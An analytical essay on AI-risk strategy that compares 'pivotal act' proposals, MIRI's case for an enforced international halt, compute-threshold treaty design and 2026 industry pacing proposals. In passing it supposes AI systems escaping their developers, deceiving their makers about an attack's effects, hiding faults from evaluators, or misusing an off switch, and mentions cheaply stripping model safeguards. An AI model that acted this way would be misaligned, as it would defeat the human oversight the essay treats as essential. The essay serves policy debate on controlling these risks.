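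One possible pivotal act is to make some people much more intelligent than anyone alive. Another is to copy fifty researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each over 800 years of thinking time in a month. A third is to use a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. The third, which critics usually have in mind, is the only one that requires stopping other people.

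### Why Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to act

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a safe first AI would not be enough. He expects five other projects to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, and later projects to need less and less computing power to do it. He compares a safe but weak AI to a sponge, which is also very safe but wouldn't stop a careless company from ending the world six months later.

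Yudkowsky described a possible sequence in a 2021 chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. DeepMind might build AGI first and hold back, and Anthropic might do the same a year later. Within about two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another, and one of them would make it too powerful.

So the careful group would have to use its lead to stop the rest. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks an AI weak enough to be harmless couldn't do anything that large, because if it could, people would be able to name such an act by now. The group also couldn't train its AI by trial and error on the real task, because other people would notice the first failed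 attempt.

Paul Christiano thinks the pivotal act framing is mistaken. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which would have to be decisive. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow. The LessWrong user lc agrees in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, and says the term "pivotal act" misleads readers into overestimating how powerful an AI must be before it can help.

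Pessimists replied to lc that the models of 2026 are much better at writing software than at the conceptual research that alignment needs. If that remains true, ordinary progress will help the careless projects more than the careful ones, and Yudkowsky's time limit still applies.

### Power without consent

Christiano also objects to the power such an act requires. A company able to shut down everyone else's AI projects could also dictate a new world order. States would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. A government that learned of the plan would have strong reason to seize the laboratory before it could act.

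This objection applies even if the group has good intentions. People in other countries would lose their AI projects, and perhaps much of their computing, because of a decision they had no part in and couldn't appeal. They would also have only the group's word that it would stop there.

Christiano concedes that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards. But he thinks the chance of it is much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. For someone that pessimistic about alignment, even a very unlikely treaty may be a better bet than a pivotal act that first requires aligning a dangerous AI.

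### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, who also works on existential risk from AI, argues that intending to perform a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can do it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might hack into their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things.

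An organisation that plans a pivotal act has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice this and refuse to work with it. As it grows, its members will know one another less well, and they will suspect that new employees who question the plan might betray it. The team would be most likely to act rashly if it ever got a powerful AI, because it would feel pressure to use the AI before competitors could shut the project down or defend themselves.

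The intention also frightens other companies, which learn from departing employees that a rival is willing to attack their property. People at those companies may fear being hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They also want to keep some control over the future and to try their own ideas about safety, so they work faster and take more risks. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that the head of a company planning such an attack would have reason to fear its own staff. Someone willing to break into other people's laboratories for the greater good might decide that it also required leaving with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

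Critch had heard the case for forcible acts from dozens of people, and sets it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

He accepts the first step. He would accept the second if it were reworded so that "the world" lets the other projects continue, because the first group isn't the only one that could stop them. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a company will probably develop other startling capabilities before AGI and can show them to neutral, influential outsiders. Once those people believe in the danger, they can help regulate AGI.

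Critch thinks humanity should have some tools for destroying hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. An AGI that plans an attack on other people's property might also be deceiving its makers about what the attack will do.

One commenter replied that the people Critch criticizes are "just much more pessimistic" about persuading global institutions, rather than committing a fallacy, and that telling them humanity should do something doesn't give them a plan. That is a fair description of the disagreement. The third step is much easier to defend if one assumes that persuasion will fail, though the intention still does harm.

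Critch proposes instead to spread the work among many institutions. For example, several states and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system" that would include a far more secure internet and devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the global dictatorship operating these devices, and what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring. He said he chose a frightening example of his own because proposals sound less scary when they are vague.

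Yudkowsky is right that dividing a job among ten institutions doesn't make it voluntary for an eleventh that refuses. But his reply doesn't address Critch's point about rivals. If several governments worked openly, an AI company would have less reason to expect a secret attack by a competitor.

### The worst actor may act first

If the first group with a powerful AI can stop all the others, every group has a reason to be first. Critch expects that companies afraid of another company's pivotal act will try to "get there first" with their own. This race could favour the least careful company.

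Suppose a careful group has an AI strong enough for a pivotal act in January and wants to test it for a year. A reckless group gets one in July, tests it for a month, and acts in August, five months before the careful group is ready. If the careful group knows this, it will cut its tests short. Herd fears that decent people would hesitate while the most ruthless owner of an AGI attacked, and that fear applies here too. A would-be tyrant could also call a coup a pivotal act, and might believe it.

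Pessimists would expect the reckless group to lose control of its AI, causing extinction rather than tyranny. Even if they are right, that makes the race no better. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky himself warned that everybody would die if builders worried so much about an arms race that they pushed too fast.

### A limited act that buys time

Pessimists defend pivotal acts by arguing that the act should decide as little as possible about the long-term future. MIRI (2017) gave the fullest version of this argument in a fundraising appeal. Somebody first builds an AI with only the capabilities needed to end the immediate danger, and aligns it as carefully as possible. A stable period follows, in which people improve their judgement and solve the rest of the alignment problem. Humanity waits until after that to decide what kind of long-term future it wants. MIRI warned that anyone who rushed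 to lock in one vision of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

This is far from a plan to rule the world. MIRI also wanted the group to have "trustworthy command", a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety. It believed no existing project met all its conditions. But requiring trustworthy leaders doesn't provide a way to find them, or to remove them if they change.

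Yudkowsky's 2016 page on moral hazard, which discusses would-be "God-Emperors", also proposes as a safeguard that the programmers and their overseers should both have to agree to each task before the AI carries it out, since the overseers may be even less trustworthy than the programmers. Neither group should be able to bypass the other in practice. For example, if the overseers could redevelop the technology within a month so that it answered only to them, they wouldn't really need the programmers' agreement.

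### Would two keys be enough?

Requiring two agreements could greatly reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose each side has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of giving in to the temptation to abuse the AI in any year. If the programmers alone controlled the AI, the chance that they abused it within ten years would be about 65%. If both sides had to give in during the same year, and their temptations were independent, the chance would be under 10%.

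The two sides' temptations would probably not be independent, because each could gain an empire by agreeing with the other and they would be working together under great strain. After all, both officers on the Soviet submarine agreed to launch its nuclear torpedo.

It would also be hard to meet the condition that neither side can bypass the other. Retraining an existing model usually costs far less than building one, as Esvelt found with an open model. Changing whom an advanced AI obeys might take more work, but the programmers would have the skills to do it, and anyone who stole a copy could try.

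The overseers would also have to understand what they were approving. Christiano thinks this is manageable, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagrees, and thinks people might need months or years to be sure that machines designed to attack chips wouldn't attack anything else. If a rival were close behind, the overseers might have to approve the plan before they were sure.

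A successful act would weaken the safeguard. Before the act, other companies and governments have their own AI and some ability to resist. Afterwards, the group has the only powerful AI and decides when the stable period ends. Requiring approval from more parties, such as a court or several governments, would make abuse less likely, but each of them might leak a plan that depends on surprise, or block it until a careless project catches up.

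The two-key rule protects each side from the other but gives no one else a key. Yudkowsky's page shows that he takes the temptation of power seriously. He was nonetheless prepared to accept a temporary concentration of power because he thought the alternative was extinction.

### If nobody can control a superintelligence, who could perform the act?

The idea of a pivotal act seems to contradict the pessimists' main argument. If that argument rules out a dictator using a superintelligence to conquer the world, it also rules out a careful company using one to save it.

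Pessimists answer that the company would use a different kind of AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own, with an AI that carries out a series of limited human orders. A task-directed AI can ask its users questions before and during a task, and because each task has an end, the AI gains nothing by pursuing it forever. It also needs to understand much less about human values. Telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of right and wrong.

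The AI's makers might also restrict what it can think about. A "behaviorist genie" would know a lot about physics and engineering but couldn't model human minds in detail. It might design advanced machines and still be poor at manipulating its operators. Arbital says that these limits might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

In the comments on that page, Christiano doubts that taking orders makes an AI much safer. He thinks an AI that predicted what its users would ask for, and did it, would make mostly harmless mistakes, while an AI that had to consult people about every decision would be at a huge disadvantage against rivals.

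*AGI Ruin* says that the builders would have to run even this "limited" system at a level where it could kill everybody, and rely on its design to stop it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain it. He wrote in the same essay that nobody was on course to align even this kind of AI. His view is consistent because he describes what survival would take and expects people to fail at it.

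But an AI that could stop every other AI project on a human's orders could presumably also help its owners conquer the world. Arbital acknowledges that this danger comes from the AI's obedience. People are tempted to misuse a Sovereign mainly while they are building it, whereas the users of an AI that takes orders are tempted for as long as they have it. So a pessimist who estimates the chance of misuse from the chance that someone controls a full superintelligence sets the upper bound too low. It should also include the chance that someone controls a narrower AI strong enough for a pivotal act.

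Suppose there is a 3% chance that some group gets an AI capable of a pivotal act, and that one in three such groups would use it to rule (both numbers are invented). The chance of tyranny by this route is then only 1%, compared with a 97% chance that nobody gets such an AI. But tyranny would still be the outcome in a third of the cases where a pivotal act was possible. People who hope for a pivotal act therefore have to care about who would carry it out, however unlikely they think success is.

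### How MIRI came to prefer an international agreement

In 2004, MIRI, under its earlier name, still planned to build the first superintelligence itself. By the spring of 2016, according to Yudkowsky (2016) in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on limited systems. MIRI's fundraising appeal of December 2017 gave such a system the central role in ending the immediate danger.

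Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that it wasn't trying to develop AGI. MIRI hoped its research would help whoever did.

That hope had faded by December 2020, when Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Yet in September 2021 Yudkowsky still had little faith in governments. He said that even a handful of major ones couldn't stop others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it, and he feared that officials would respond to public alarm by insisting that their own country must have AGI first. *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, argued that a pivotal act was necessary.

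MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, after ChatGPT had made many more people take AI seriously. That March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI first among its objectives. It wrote that "until recently" it had had much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy were its top priority, and in 2025 Barnett and Scher argued for a halt rather than a US national project.

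The public's receptiveness is some evidence for Critch's earlier claim that outsiders could come to help once they saw what AI could do. But despair about alignment was also a major reason for MIRI's change. In its update, MIRI called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and said every other known plan was even less likely to work.

MIRI still aimed to buy time. According to the update, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should stop attempting alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, pursue human enhancement, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Arbital had listed such enhancement as a possible pivotal act years earlier. MIRI also wanted the halt to last until people could keep these systems away from "malicious or incautious actors", so it gave misuse some weight.

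An agreement among governments avoids much of the objection about consent, because governments can negotiate openly and some are accountable to voters. It also doesn't require an obedient AI powerful enough to conquer the world. But a country that refused to sign might still face force, so MIRI now has to answer the question Yudkowsky asked Critch about who would do the enforcing and what they would do to those who refused.

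## Would an enforced global halt deal with every source of risk?

MIRI expects the United States and China to enforce a halt, leading a coalition of as many countries as they can persuade or pressure to join. MIRI presents the halt as a remedy for both misuse and misalignment, although it ranks misuse much lower. These positions are compatible because a company that would lose control of a superintelligence, a dictator who hopes to rule through one and a cult that wants to release one all need somebody to build it. If nobody does, all three dangers are avoided, regardless of which was most likely to cause a catastrophe.

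In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted attacks, wars and economic upheaval. They want a halt mainly because humanity might not survive misaligned AI, but they add that people who don't worry about misalignment may support a halt because of the other dangers. Their case is strongest for dangers that require a superintelligence, and much weaker for harm that people can do with existing models.

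### How the halt would work

Barnett and Scher ask governments to start by building an "off switch", the means to stop dangerous AI projects, before agreeing on whether to use it. MIRI was already calling for this in 2024. A halt could then have three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developers. They would then pause development for months or years while they negotiated, and finally begin a moratorium that might last for decades.

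Scher and colleagues turned this idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. Its main limits are on the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either country could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

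The ban would have covered some models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspection. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. A cluster small enough to escape the rules would be a very slow way to break the ban, since 16 H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations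 and about two years to perform 10^24.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating on it easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, few enough for governments to interview them about their work. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. If those failed, members could disrupt the forbidden project by other means.

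Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and governments have strong controls on misuse. World leaders might also want to deal with power concentration first. So although misalignment is the main reason for the halt, solving alignment might not be enough to end it.

### MIRI's ratings of four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In a US national project, the government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under light regulation, companies carry on much as they do now. In the last scenario, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening sabotage. They rate each scenario on four risks, including lock-in, in which harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a global dictatorship.

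| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, based on their general descriptions of the scenarios rather than calculated from data. Someone who thinks alignment is easier would fill in the first column differently.

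Even on MIRI's ratings, a halt would be no better than light regulation or threats of sabotage at preventing lock-in. It would also be no better than a national project at preventing misuse, because a government that guarded its AI closely would keep it from terrorists. The halt's biggest advantage is that it is the only option rated low for the risk of losing control. Barnett and Scher also list a drawback, which is that a halt is "not a complete strategy", since humanity would still have to decide how to proceed afterwards.

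One reader objected that the table puts recoverable and irrecoverable catastrophes side by side. "War" might mean a conflict that kills under a million people or one that ends civilisation, and "misuse" might mean a billion dollars of damage or human extinction. Suppose "high" means a 30% chance in every column. The expected death toll would then be 30 million for a war that would kill 100 million people and 2.4 billion for extinction, yet both would get the same rating. Another reader agreed, but replied that people can decide for themselves which columns matter most.

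The objection doesn't weaken MIRI's ranking, since giving extinction more weight makes the halt look even better. It matters more to an official who doubts that AI will escape control, because that official has to compare a risk of war with a risk of terrorism, and the table doesn't show how bad either would be.

### What people could still do with existing models

The draft treaty is more permissive than the halt in Barnett and Scher's agenda and lets people keep using existing models, so the agenda's low rating for misuse may not apply to the treaty.

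By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using those with published weights. To prevent large improvements, they would ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. But removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer operations, and Esvelt's experiment with an open model cost a few hundred dollars. Renting 16 H100s for a week costs several thousand, so training on the scale of Esvelt's experiment would probably fall well below even the level at which inspectors must approve it.

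MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda argues that the monitoring needed for a halt would also deal with misuse. It would help against a group that needed a large data centre, but inspectors watching large data centres wouldn't notice someone running a downloaded model on a few chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that this gap is hard to close because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. If a model were itself dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which might not be feasible.

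Ordering companies to delete a catastrophically dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, so he wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. He includes models that can substantially speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

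In August 2026 Barnett still thought that existing systems fell outside this category. That view is getting harder to defend, since Anthropic treats its current models as able to help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. If current models do belong in the category, limits on training would come too late to protect people from them, but could still prevent more dangerous models.

Under a halt, a ruler could also keep using existing AI to read citizens' messages or harass opponents, because the draft treaty limits training, chips and research but not the use of permitted models. A successful halt would give such a regime more time, since no superintelligence would arrive and end it.

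### Who would watch the enforcers?

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an executive council that could add members later. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections, so a one-party state would hold a permanent veto. Countries outside the treaty couldn't legally own large clusters of AI chips. This arrangement protects the two countries well against each other, but everybody else would have very little protection if they acted together.

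Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They propose to limit that power by defining it narrowly, dividing it among several countries and using it openly. They also argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

If alignment is nearly impossible, as pessimists think, hardly anyone will have an aligned superintelligence to rule with, so a race to superintelligence will seldom lead to that kind of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race has a 95% chance of ending in extinction and a 2% chance of ending in lasting tyranny, while a halt has a 10% chance of turning into a lasting tyranny. The halt is then five times as likely to produce a tyranny. A pessimist should still prefer the halt because it prevents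 extinction, but shouldn't recommend it as protection against tyrants. Someone who thinks life under a cruel ruler could be worse than extinction has to take the 10% very seriously.

MIRI argues in a footnote to its *Summary* that any safe path requires some central control over AI, and that the danger of abuse depends on who sets that control up. It considers the risk of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if many countries build the off switch together. It would be much more worried about a halt imposed by one country after winning the AI race, which would resemble a pivotal act.

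The off switch would also need protection from unauthorized use. Barnett and Scher list as open research questions how to stop officials from using it in a power grab, hackers from breaking into it, and a misaligned AI from using it to shut down its competitors.

### What if a country refused?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up, perhaps within a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover everyone, including countries that never agreed to it.

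Nuclear treaties are a mixed precedent for a halt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single failure of the treaty they propose. They compare one superintelligence built in violation of it to a mass nuclear exchange.

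Leaders who believed that would do a great deal to stop such a project. Barnett writes that in extreme cases governments might have to disrupt one with military force. This is hard to reconcile with the agenda's low rating for war, which assumes that countries cooperate. Once a capable state refuses, the situation starts to resemble the sabotage scenario, which the agenda rates as high.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in each year of a halt there is a 2% chance that a country defies it seriously enough for others to consider an attack, and that one such crisis in five leads to war. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one war is about 11%. Someone who expects extinction without a halt would accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably decide that the halt is more dangerous than going without one, especially if the war could be nuclear.

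MIRI can reply that a race also risks war, and the agenda does rate that risk as high for a US national project. Barnett adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably carry out their threats to enforce a halt, which should deter most countries from breaking it. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. But a missile silo is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run, and governments may not want foreign inspectors in their military data centres. A country could therefore be attacked because others wrongly suspected it of running a forbidden project.

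### Could limits on computing hold?

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Took Under 10^26 FLOPs to Train* (2026). Outside estimates had usually been too high. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing an important basis for AI research.

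Some existing laws and proposals apply only from 10^26 upward, so they would not cover these models. McCandlish gave this as a reason not to rely on that threshold alone, and said that doing so had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead.

MIRI's ban starts at 10^24, ten times lower still, so Anthropic's figure alone doesn't show that the draft treaty would fail. The greater danger is that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing needed to train a model. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train would fit under MIRI's limit once that number fell a hundredfold. That would take a little over four years at the threefold yearly reduction Scher and colleagues use as their estimate, or just over one year at the sixtyfold reduction that is the highest estimate Barnett cites. Such progress would also let smaller,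 hidden clusters train dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

Anthropic's figure also gives an idea of what cheating would take. About 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year would perform 10^26 operations and cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. Real training uses chips less efficiently, so a secret project might need two or three times as many. It would also need chips for experiments and engineers who knew Anthropic's methods. Even so, many governments and a good number of companies could afford it.

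backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most treaties that depend on monitoring computing. The pseudonymous writer was thinking especially of Plan A, a proposal to share advances in algorithms publicly on the assumption that governments would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. One reply pointed out that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models. Its author guessed that the strongest ones had taken perhaps 3 × 10^26 operations, so the most dangerous abilities might still need clusters that inspectors could find. Another concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

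The draft treaty depends heavily on its restrictions on research for this reason. If those restrictions worked, the limit of 10^24 might hold for a long time. But governments would find it much harder to check what people are thinking about than to count chips, and interviewing researchers would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves. Developers could also evade the rules by splitting a training run among many small clusters. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of a cluster, but they would then have to inspect far more people.

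Better hardware might eventually help. Engineers have proposed chips that report their location or destroy themselves if tampered with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical, and new designs take years to reach the market and longer to replace old ones. Barnett suggests that if governments couldn't trust such devices, they could switch their chips off and let rivals inspect them. That would be convincing, but it would end most of the useful work of existing models.

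All of this gives MIRI a reason to want a treaty soon. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for defending its claim that superintelligence is deadly much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and is needed now. Barnett supplies some of the missing argument about timing. Most changes that would make a halt impossible are hard or impossible to reverse, and people may not recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This is a good argument for preparing for a halt, even for someone who isn't yet convinced that governments should impose one.

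### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals from inside the AI industry in 2026 asked for less than a halt. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were worried about AI that does the research leading to stronger AI, so the letter mainly addresses loss of control. Like Barnett and Scher's proposal for an off switch, it calls for building the ability to slow down before anyone has agreed to use it.

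Amodei's proposals cover more kinds of risk. In September, he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as reasons for slowing down. In November, he followed with five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Three would require companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators with the same access as employees. The other two would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and pace the frontier as a whole, including by giving the government power to block risky training.

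Tests and audits address both misuse and misalignment, because evaluators can check whether a model helps terrorists and whether it deceives its developers. Evaluators inside a company might also notice an executive giving a model secret loyalties. Amodei's proposed speed limit mostly addresses misalignment. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait for itself.

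Pessimists doubt that two or three months of testing would reveal a fault that a clever model tried to hide. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, slowing down only delays the catastrophe, unless people use the time to agree on a halt.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Better security protects against misuse too, because it makes models harder to steal. Separately, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse filters.

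The six-week delay may do little to slow dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, around a twentieth of its length. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors haven't stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic finds a serious fault during those weeks, or if other companies copy it.

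Others are working on how companies could prove that they had slowed down. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing between research and customers. In their example, research into stronger AI takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it. They warn that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version of their method, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training, and cross them only once they can understand and monitor AI better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but warned that basing a limit on this measure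 has drawbacks. Both ideas are aimed at loss of control. Moving computing from research to customers might even make misuse slightly more likely, by giving more people access to a company's models.

On 12 November, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

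If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five of the leading developers would have to stop building stronger models, which would reduce the risk of losing control of one and prevent new kinds of misuse. The court couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and it would have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing. If Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly Chinese companies would catch up, the victory might delay stronger models by about six months.
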